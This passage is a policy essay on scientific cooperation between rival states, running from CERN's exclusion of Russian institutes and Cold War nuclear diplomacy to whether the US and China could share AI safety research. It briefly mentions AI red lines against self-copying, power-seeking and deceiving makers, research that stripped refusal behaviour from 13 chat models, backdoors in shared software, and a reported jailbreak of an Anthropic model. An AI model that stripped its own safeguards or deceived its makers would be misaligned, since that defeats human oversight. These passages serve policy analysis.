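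About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked with CERN before Russia invaded Ukraine, including several hundred at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). By 2024, CERN's break with the institutes would affect fewer than 500 of them. CERN excluded people by employer, not nationality, so about 90 Russians stayed by finding jobs at institutes in other countries. The roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to their data for a year. CERN and its partners also had to replace the 2.3 million Swiss francs a year that Russia contributed to running costs and the 50 million francs' worth of equipment it had promised.

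JINR is an international organisation with 16 member countries and a separate agreement with CERN, which CERN's council decided to leave in place. However, JINR and CERN removed each other's observer status, cancelled joint conferences and seminars, and cannot start new projects together. Only scientists already involved with CERN can take part in the remaining work.

Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's main experiments, thinks the exception makes little sense. She told Physics Today that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes that are under sanctions for helping the Russian military. Russia provides nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its staff. Supporters of exclusion also argue that Russian institutes publicly backed the war and that any joint research may help the Russian army. *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), published by the Ukrainian outlet European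 Pravda, extends the argument to other projects. It claims that a state that systematically breaks international law should not keep its place in shared science without an open political debate.

Opponents say that exclusion punishes researchers who have no control over their government and closes a channel that both sides may need later. Sasha Glazov, a physicist in Hamburg who grew up in Dubna, fears that young Russians who can't work at CERN may put their skills to military use instead. His worry is plausible, though he offers no evidence that this has happened. The 1920s give opponents some support, because excluded scientists became more nationalistic and refused to return when they could. But the comparison with CERN is imperfect, because the boycott of German scientists continued for years after the fighting ended, while CERN acted during a war.

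Gerson Sher spent half a century promoting Soviet-American scientific cooperation, but he supports the boycott. He would extend it to JINR if its scientists are helping the war effort, and he expects relationships to resume when the war ends. He does not think the Cold War is a good comparison because, he said, "It's a hot war."

### Why other projects kept Russia

Russia is still a full member of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, along with China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. All seven met there in June 2026. That month ITER's head travelled to Saint Petersburg to sign a new research agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute, and Russia's science minister visited the reactor in July, according to ITER's *Member visit* (2026).

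Cooperation on the International Space Station also continued. In July 2022, five months after the invasion, the American and Russian space agencies agreed to fly each other's astronauts. The Arctic Council, made up of the eight countries with Arctic territory, was disrupted more. In March 2022, the seven members other than Russia stopped attending its meetings, which Russia was chairing. They restarted projects without Russia that June, and the council's technical working groups began meeting online with Russians again in 2024.

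| Project | Could the others exclude Russia? | What they would lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russian institutes | Yes, by not renewing an agreement | Skilled staff and about 50 million francs in equipment | Ended in November 2024 |
| CERN and JINR | Yes, by ending a separate agreement | Scientists and a link to 16 countries | Continues, with no new projects |
| ITER | No | Specialised parts and 9.1% of the cost | Continues |
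| Space station | No practical way | Thrusters that help keep it in orbit | Continues |
| Arctic Council | No, but they could stop attending | Data on about half the Arctic coast | Paused, then partly resumed |

Legal obstacles explain only part of the pattern. ITER's founding agreement lets members leave but not expel one another, a European Commission official told the European Parliament, according to Science|Business. But CERN could have ended its agreement with JINR and chose not to.

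Physical dependence matters more where it exists. Russian thrusters help keep the space station in orbit, and American solar panels supply most of its electricity. About nine-tenths of ITER members' contributions are finished parts, and Russia supplied one of the giant magnets and makes devices that heat the fuel. Europe could probably replace the Russian parts, but that would further delay a project that is already late. CERN's losses were small enough for its members to cover.

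The other members' politics also matter. European states, most of them supporters of Ukraine, control CERN's council, while any change to ITER's rules would need the agreement of China and India, which have not joined Western sanctions. Realtid's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* reports that some members of the European Parliament have asked whether the EU plans to phase out its reliance on Russia at ITER. The reactor's importance to Europe's energy plans could make it too valuable to disrupt, but could also make dependence on Russia harder to defend.

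The US-China AI dialogue has none of these protections. Neither country supplies hardware or staff that the other would miss if talks stopped.

### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto called on scientists from both blocs to meet and assess the dangers of nuclear weapons. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including seven Americans and three Soviets, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences became a regular event and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Soviet participants came with their government's approval. A US Senate subcommittee treated this approval as a sign that the meetings served Soviet propaganda, but it also meant the Soviet scientists could take ideas back to people in power.

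Historians still argue over how much Pugwash contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963. Washington and Moscow had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Moscow suspected they would be spies.

At an unofficial Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that could record tremors on a country's territory without foreign staff. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in December, offering President John F. Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

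It did not become part of the treaty. Kennedy's government wanted at least seven inspections, and the final agreement banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions from outside. Public alarm over radioactive fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis could explain that agreement without any influence from Pugwash. Informal contacts also did some harm. Conversations with American officials led Khrushchev to believe that Washington would accept about three inspections, and he felt deceived when it asked for more.

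### Cutting some exchanges and starting others

The American and Soviet academies of sciences had exchanged researchers since 1959. In January 1980, weeks after the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet authorities exiled Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later campaigned for human rights, had condemned the invasion. The US National Academy of Sciences responded in February by suspending its joint seminars and workshops with the Soviet academy, at first for six months, but it allowed individual visits to continue.

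In the same year, the American academy created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control, whose members included physicists who had advised presidents on nuclear weapons. The committee began private meetings with Soviet counterparts in 1981. The American academy thus cut back the events that gave the Soviet academy prestige while opening a small channel on preventing nuclear war.

The suspension did not free Sakharov, who remained in Gorky until Mikhail Gorbachev let him return in December 1986. But it did little harm to safety, because the people discussing nuclear weapons kept meeting. The International Research Council made no such exception in 1919.

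The committee began similar meetings with Chinese scientists in 1988, and in 2008 the two sides published a joint English-Chinese glossary of nuclear terms. Scientists can do similar work on AI without a summit, by defining the "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi left undefined.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused, saying in part that nobody could verify a complete ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor each country's main test site. The physicist Thomas Cochran led the American side, and Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist with access to Gorbachev, arranged the agreement on the Soviet side.

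By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site, and they soon had two more stations. They staffed the stations themselves, whereas the Pugwash scientists had wanted to use black boxes for the same purpose 24 years earlier. The region's hard rock carried high-frequency vibrations well, which helped show that seismometers could detect much smaller explosions than sceptics assumed.

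The project had limits. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the tests. They were private citizens, so their data did not commit the US government to anything. In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to cut funds for most American tests if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing, but it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev that October. The United States stopped testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1996 it signed a complete ban, which has not entered into force.

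The project mattered most as a precedent. It put foreign instruments near one of the most secret sites in the Soviet Union before any government inspectors had gone there, and similar remote sensors are now among the proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements.

### How far scientists changed policy

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces: The Transnational Movement to End the Cold War* (1999). He argues that scientists, doctors and peace campaigners in contact with Westerners changed Soviet policy on nuclear tests, missile defences and conventional forces.

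Missile defence is one of his best examples. In the 1960s Soviet leaders saw defences as plainly good, and Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin argued for them to President Lyndon Johnson in 1967. American scientists had been telling Soviet colleagues, at Pugwash and in smaller bilateral meetings, that defences would only make each side build more missiles. In 1972 Moscow signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

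In Evangelista's explanation, few people could reach the top Soviet leaders, but a scientist who persuaded them could change policy quickly because nobody outside the leadership could block it. American scientists could easily get a hearing but had trouble changing policy, because Congress, the weapons laboratories and the armed services also had influence. The seismic project fits this explanation, since Velikhov could arrange it in Moscow within weeks while the American administration kept its position for years.

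Critics doubt that ideas were the main cause of the Soviet retreat. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in a 2000–01 article in the journal *International Security*, attributed it mainly to economic decline, which made the arms race unaffordable. On missile defence, Moscow also had reason to fear that the United States would build a better system. If leaders pick the experts whose advice suits them, scientists may supply the justification for decisions that leaders have already made under other pressures.

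The critics explain the timing well, since scientists had given Leonid Brezhnev much the same advice with less success. But economic pressure does not explain why Gorbachev let foreigners bring seismometers to Kazakhstan, because doing so saved no money. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Evangelista's, that scientists rarely made leaders want restraint but gave those who already wanted it a tested way to proceed.

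### Dialogues between AI scientists

The closest AI equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers. They met in Britain in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners. Participants at the Beijing meeting proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers.

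Other channels are closer to government. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, with former officials on both sides. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and another Western company had met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. Company staff know how the most powerful systems work, which few academics now do, but they have trade secrets to protect.

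None of these meetings has yet produced a technical proposal that a government adopted as its own, as happened with the black boxes. Xi's repeated call for AI to remain under human control matches what the scientists recommended, but officials in both countries had their own reasons for saying so. Participants in informal talks can also pass on bad news, as may have happened at the Shanghai nuclear dialogue before Beijing suspended official talks in 2024.

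The American and Chinese governments have meanwhile made contact harder. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but two weeks later Trump said Chinese students were welcome. That year NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, opened a second site in Mexico City, partly because many researchers could not get American visas. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

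Professional bodies trying to obey sanctions can also cut people off. In May 2019 the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes journals, barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers after the US government restricted exports to the firm. Chinese researchers protested, and the IEEE lifted the ban within days, once the government clarified the rules. Dialogue organisers could face the same uncertainty in a crisis unless sanctions clearly exempt them.

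### What a boycott of AI research could reach

A boycott like the one in 1919 would restrict AI research less than it restricted chemistry. Researchers post papers online, where colleagues in an enemy country can read them the same day, and Chinese companies release many models for anyone to download. The First World War delayed a German journal's arrival at Harvard by 500 days, but a similar delay now would require governments to censor publication.

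But a boycott could stop researchers from visiting each other, working together and talking privately. Those contacts matter for safety because published papers rarely include failed experiments or suspicions that a test is unreliable. A boycott could also keep Chinese researchers out of American laboratories and universities, which would be a large loss for the United States. MacroPolo, a former Chicago think tank, found that 47% of the leading AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. If Iaria and colleagues' results apply, the loss would be greatest among the best researchers in the fields that depend most on foreign work.

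A boycott would have almost no effect on access to the leading AI companies' unpublished methods, because trade secrecy already hides them from rivals at home and abroad. Nor would it affect military programmes, which are also secret. It would most affect academics who publish openly, including many who work on safety.

The successful channels of the Cold War all operated while American and Soviet forces avoided fighting each other. Pugwash met during the Berlin and Cuban crises, and the academies' committee met while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, but no American participant had to justify talking to people whose army was killing Americans. The First World War is a better guide to a direct war. It stopped nearly all international scientific conferences and drew leading chemists into making poison gas.

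Some knowledge still passed between the warring sides through neutral countries. In 1916 Willem de Sitter, an astronomer in the Netherlands, sent Einstein's new theory of gravity to Arthur Eddington in Britain, and in 1919 British astronomers tested it during a solar eclipse. Iaria and colleagues found no wartime decline in how much foreign research scientists in neutral countries cited. In a war between the United States and China, a researcher in a country that both sides still trusted might be able to pass on research as de Sitter did, provided that neither government treated it as intelligence.

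## Whether safety research is shared with an enemy

Einstein's theory of gravity could reach Britain from Berlin in 1916 partly because no army had a use for it. Research that makes a dangerous technology safer is harder to share, because the same result may also improve a weapon. In 1946 the United States stopped sharing even civilian atomic research with Britain, its closest ally, but in 1962 it told the Soviet Union, its main enemy, how to keep Soviet officers from firing nuclear weapons without permission.

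### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear bombs before anyone knew how to make one. In the 1930s he patented his ideas for a chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction sets off others, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. After scientists discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium, Szilard and other refugees in the United States tried to get physicists to agree not to publish research on the subject.

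According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, they proposed in March 1939 that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but delay the printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. British and American physicists were willing, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. The French doubted that everyone would comply, feared losing credit and funding, and had read a mistaken news release that suggested the secret was already out. Their next paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

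The Americans succeeded a year later, when Germany was overrunning France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee decided which to hold back, and he told editors he expected those papers to be published eventually with their original dates. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the US government's official account, describes the scheme as voluntary and still nominally in effect in June 1945.

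The most important result they withheld may have been Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson's 1940 measurement showing that carbon would work as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret but gave in when a senior colleague asked. German scientists later got the carbon measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though Germany's bomb programme also had other problems.

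Szilard was less worried about the discovery by Richard Roberts's group in Washington that fission releases a few neutrons some seconds late. He considered it harmless because so few neutrons could not sustain a chain reaction. These late neutrons make a reactor controllable by slowing changes in its power enough for operators to respond. They are useless in a bomb, which explodes in a tiny fraction of a second. So physicists published a basic fact of reactor safety while they hid findings that would help build a bomb. But safety and weapons research overlapped, because a controllable reactor can also produce plutonium for weapons.

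### The law that cut off Britain

Britain had worked with the United States on the atomic bomb and expected to continue. A State Department record shows that President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum in November 1945 calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. By May 1946 they disagreed about what the phrase meant. Acheson (1946) reported in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* that the British prime minister had urged his Canadian counterpart to take a strong position on it.

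Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The law made it a crime to pass on "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information, and the maximum penalty was death, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. An early version of the bill had allowed some scientific exchange with other countries, but Canada's discovery of a Soviet spy ring that included a British physicist made Congress less trusting.

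Britain built its own reactors and tested its own bomb in 1952. In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada had informally agreed to reopen discussion of nine subjects, including health and safety. Wider cooperation on weapons had to wait until Congress changed the law in the 1950s. In October 1957 a British reactor at Windscale caught fire as its operators tried to release energy stored in its graphite. More American data on graphite might have helped them, but nobody can say whether it would have prevented the fire.

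### Locks for the other side's weapons

In the early 1960s, American officials worried about their nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which were stationed with allied forces under light guard. Engineers developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon. President John F. Kennedy ordered them for the weapons in Europe in June 1962.

His officials also wanted the Soviet Union to know about the locks. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war that destroyed American cities. Soviet leaders who knew that American weapons were locked would also have less reason to strike first out of fear of an unauthorised attack. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals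 Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information. The Soviet Union also adopted locks, but public evidence does not show how much the American disclosure contributed.

The United States secretly helped France with its nuclear weapons from the early 1970s. American law restricted the sharing of weapons designs, so American scientists listened to French plans and indicated whether the French were on the right track. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed this arrangement in 1989. The help reportedly went well beyond nuclear safety, to missiles and warheads.

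American officials were more hesitant with China and Pakistan. Chinese scientists reportedly asked about the locks in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration turned them down. American and Chinese laboratories worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material from 1994, but the collaboration ended in 1999 amid American accusations of Chinese spying.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its nuclear weapons, but not the locks used on American ones. Some officials feared that the locks would reveal too much about American designs. Lawyers also pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans helping countries it does not recognise as nuclear powers, such as Pakistan, to make nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable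 Pakistan's weapons.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared US decisions about sharing nuclear safety techniques with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. He argues that the outcome depends heavily on how much tacit knowledge a technique involves, meaning know-how that people learn by working together and cannot easily write down. McNaughton could explain a simple lock in a speech. Later locks were built deep into the warhead, so teaching someone to make them would mean discussing the warhead's design over many meetings. Scientists can do this only if they have built trust, as American and Russian laboratories did from the mid-1990s.

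Ding's explanation fits the pattern, but four cases cannot rule out other explanations. The treaty applied to Pakistan and not to Russia, and the spying accusations would have damaged cooperation with China however simple the technology was. Russia was also much friendlier in the 1990s than the Soviet Union had been. In these cases, Washington shared only the simple technique with an active enemy, and even then the two countries were not at war.

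### What each kind of AI safety research gives a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in cooperating with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation may make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. They judge that verification methods and shared protocols carry less risk than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations.

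This analysis covers peacetime rivalry, and several of its contributors work for organisations that promote international dialogue on AI. It is still a useful starting point for thinking about war, when the same risks would be larger and contact harder. The table applies this reasoning, and Ding's point about tacit knowledge, to five kinds of research.

| Research | What a rival gains | What the sharer risks | Can it be shared in writing? |
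|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Warning of a failure its own systems may have | Revealing a flaw that it has not yet fixed | Yes |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft, including by the sharer's spies | Losing intelligence and revealing its own defences | Standards can; practical skill mostly cannot |
| Test methods | A way to find dangerous abilities | Showing how to get more out of a model | Mostly, unless testers need the model itself |
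| Interpretability | A way to find hidden faults | Showing how to remove safeguards | Partly |
| Training for obedience | Systems that do what they are told | More useful weapons | The principle can; doing it well takes practice |

Incident reports are least risky to share once the flaw they describe has been fixed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries first agree on what counts as an AI incident, then on which details to report and to whom. Rivals could agree on a definition without discussing how anyone's models work.

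A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. Both sides benefit if terrorists cannot steal them. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common security standards without revealing the measures each company uses, as countries already do with encryption. But in a war, each side's intelligence agencies might want to steal or sabotage the other's models. A government would then have to decide whether it feared a leak to third parties more than it valued its own access to the enemy's models. Washington did not face this choice with nuclear locks, because it had no plans to steal Soviet warheads.

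Tests are risky to share when they have to show the most a model can do, because the methods for drawing out its full ability, called elicitation, can also make the model more useful. One early example was the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some companies have since built into their products. A test for skill at making weapons also gives a developer a score to improve on. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk, so rivals could compare these even while keeping others secret.

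Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could stop 13 open chat models from refusing harmful requests by removing a single pattern from their internal activity. This finding could help a defender understand why safeguards are fragile, or help an attacker remove them.

The hardest case is training that makes models follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. This makes models less likely to give harmful answers but also much more useful. The basic method has been public since 2017 and Chinese companies use it, so secrecy could protect only later improvements.

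### How a government could stop the sharing

The US government already has legal powers to stop much of this exchange, although each covers only part of it.

- **Classification** covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company's own research normally falls outside it. Nuclear weapons data is an exception, so a test of whether a model can help design a warhead could be secret whoever wrote it.
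- **Export controls** let the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain technology abroad. Showing it to a foreigner in the United States can also count as an export. The rules generally exempt research that is already public.
- **Secrecy orders** let the patent office stop an inventor from disclosing an application. They normally last a year and are renewable, but an order in force during a war lasts until a year after the fighting ends.
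- **Limits on foreign staff**, through visas, security clearances and export licences, could remove people who carry the know-how that papers leave out.

China has comparable powers, and in 2020 it added some recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies need permission to export.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that most guidance for researchers focuses on who the partner is and whether an item is on a control list. Little of it covers what a particular technique would give a rival. In a war, hurried officials could therefore treat a paper on incident definitions the same way as one on training weapons.

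In Breit's 1940 scheme, physicists who understood the papers decided which ones were dangerous. They all wanted the same side to win and knew nearly everyone involved. AI research is a much larger field, and researchers can put a paper online without an editor's approval.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could use these powers. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for selected organisations. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) quotes the company's statement.

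Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak (a way past a model's restrictions) that could let people use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. It called the flaw narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. A Pentagon official answered that national security mattered more than revenue.

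Anthropic then switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, instead of trying to separate users by nationality. Access later returned. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a specific advanced model for national security reasons. Earlier controls had focused on chips and the tools for making them.

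The order restricted the use of two models and did not ban anyone from publishing safety research. It could still have stopped much of that research, because researchers often need to use a model to study its faults. Read literally, the order excluded British government testers and Anthropic's own foreign safety staff as well as Chinese hackers. Like the 1946 law, it treated allies and rivals alike, and the government issued it in peacetime.

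The order may also have discouraged openness about safety. Officials acted because of a weakness in a safeguard, and if companies expect a reported jailbreak to shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users, they have a reason to report fewer jailbreaks. Officials could reply that a model able to find security flaws was too dangerous to leave available while they investigated.

### A rival's accidents and a rival's weapons

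The case for sharing safety research with an enemy is strongest when the enemy's AI failures would spread, as a runaway agent's could, and weakest when they would mostly hurt the enemy itself. If an enemy's drones misidentify targets or ignore orders, an opposing general may not want to help fix them, although the faults could also harm civilians and neutral countries.

A simple calculation shows how war changes the choice. Suppose a technique lowers the yearly chance of a cross-border accident by *p*, and that such an accident would cost the sharing country *D* and its rival *R*. As in the repeated game, *k* measures how far a country counts its rival's losses as gains. If *M* is the military cost of giving the rival more reliable weapons, sharing pays when

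*p*(*D* − *kR*) > *M*.

Let *D* and *R* both be 100 and *M* be 1.5. A technique that cuts the yearly risk from 3% to 1% is worth 2 points to a country that is indifferent to its rival's losses. That is more than *M*, so the country should share it. At *k* = 0.5 the technique is worth only 1 point, so the country should keep it secret. If the rival then rushes untested systems into service and the risk rises to 8%, a technique that cuts it to 3% is worth 2.5 points, and the country should share it as long as *M* stays the same. *M* would probably rise in a war, because the rival would be firing the improved weapons at the country that helped.

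Nuclear locks were an easy case because *M* was small. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful, though it can make leaders confident enough to spread their weapons more widely. Obedience training has a much larger *M*, because a drone that reliably follows its operator is a better weapon. For incident definitions and security standards, *M* is closer to what it was for the locks.

Both governments also have to believe the calculation. Pakistan suspected a trap in American locks, and Chinese engineers in a war would have even more reason to suspect American safety software. Publishing a method openly, so that the recipient can test and rebuild it, avoids much of this suspicion. But a government cannot take back a published method that turns out to help the enemy's weapons more than it prevents accidents.

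## Planning for the worst when a rival's programme cannot be seen

A government that classifies its AI research keeps it from the enemy's weapons designers, but also stops the enemy's analysts from judging how advanced it is. Officials who cannot see a rival's programme often prepare for the most dangerous one that the evidence does not rule out. This worst-case planning shaped American decisions about atomic bombs, missiles and Iraq. Historians now know what the rivals were doing in each case and can compare it with the forecasts.

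### The German atomic bomb

American physicists feared that Germany might be as much as two years ahead in building an atomic bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*, without positive knowledge to the contrary, they assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on one with the support of all of German industry. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had seen no intelligence on German work, and the fear helped his case for speeding up the American project.

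German officials made the opposite choice that year, judging a bomb too expensive to attempt during the war and keeping only a modest research programme on reactors. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, whose sources included a chemist at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German work would not produce a bomb.

The British reported no sign of a German bomb project but could not prove that none existed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not rely on their assessment. He wrote in January 1944 that reports of German uranium stocks and early German interest in fission first had to be "explained away".

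The Alsos mission, an intelligence team, followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out whether Germany had atomic weapons. In Strasbourg in November 1944 it found what its scientific chief, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had none, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, seems to have kept some doubts until the spring of 1945, by which time the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials. Neither the United States nor China could occupy the other's AI laboratories to settle such doubts.

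### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and in February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to be mass-producing them. In June 1959, CIA analysts accepted the claim, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history. The table compares the US intelligence estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

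| Date | Launchers deployed | Air Force forecast | Forecast by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Analysts could follow the missile tests but did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of the missiles. The first model was huge, and crews could not keep it fuelled for long. Because the tests continued, the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy this model widely.

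Some analysts noticed that the expected signs of a large Soviet missile force were missing. A working group examined about 95 suspected launch areas and could confirm only the test site. Two CIA officials, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, used the American missile programme as a guide and estimated that a large Soviet force might need up to 500,000 construction workers. The Air Force replied that American intelligence had missed the evidence. Nobody could disprove this, because American spy planes had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

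On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was due to photograph two of the suspected sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. In February the agencies' forecasts for mid-1963 had ranged from 350 to 640 launchers. In the next estimate, three months after the plane was shot down, they ranged from 200 to 700.

New sources then arrived quickly. An American Corona satellite returned the first usable pictures in August 1960, and by summer 1961 better ones showed missile complexes under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and Britain, said in spring 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing, but Parkinson and Potter think his word alone would not have settled the matter.

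The September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, 1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. It forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, when the true figure was 91. The Air Force still expected about 250. The new evidence reduced fears about Soviet long-range missiles, but it also confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe.

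The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles but overestimated Soviet strength, and the mistake was expensive. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after the Soviet successes of 1957.

### Iraq: one mistake leads to its opposite

In November 1990 American analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the 1991 war inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. This embarrassment influenced American estimates for the next decade.

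In 1999, after the inspectors had left, an American intelligence committee had no specific evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work, but it noted that the inspectors' absence gave Iraq more opportunity to do so. The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (July 2002) went further and claimed that Iraq's ability to work undetected had "undoubtedly" increased.

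In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, and could build a nuclear weapon within the decade. The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002) from their estimate also acknowledges, "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs."

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion of 2003, found that these judgements were wrong. Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks after the 1991 war and had not restarted its nuclear programme, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004). The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume some of the work if sanctions ended.

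The *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, a panel that President George W. Bush appointed, explains how American analysts reversed the burden of proof. They looked for evidence that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction, but interpreted signs of innocence as signs of concealment, and nothing analysts find can change their minds if they reason this way. For example, Iraq was buying aluminium tubes that matched the size and alloy of rocket parts it had declared to inspectors in 1996. The CIA thought the tubes were for enriching uranium and dismissed the rockets as a probable "cover story".

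Restoring inspections may not prevent a war if leaders no longer expect the findings to change their view. After inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, the IAEA concluded that the country's aluminium tubes were probably for rockets. The United States invaded anyway, and the Iraq Survey Group later confirmed the IAEA's conclusion. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on US intelligence analysts, but its mandate did not cover how leaders had used their work.

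### When the worst case was too mild

Lack of information can also make analysts complacent. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how American analysts had hoped to follow Soviet nuclear research through published papers. When Soviet security made this impossible, they instead estimated how much uranium the Soviet Union had, relying on prewar geological surveys.

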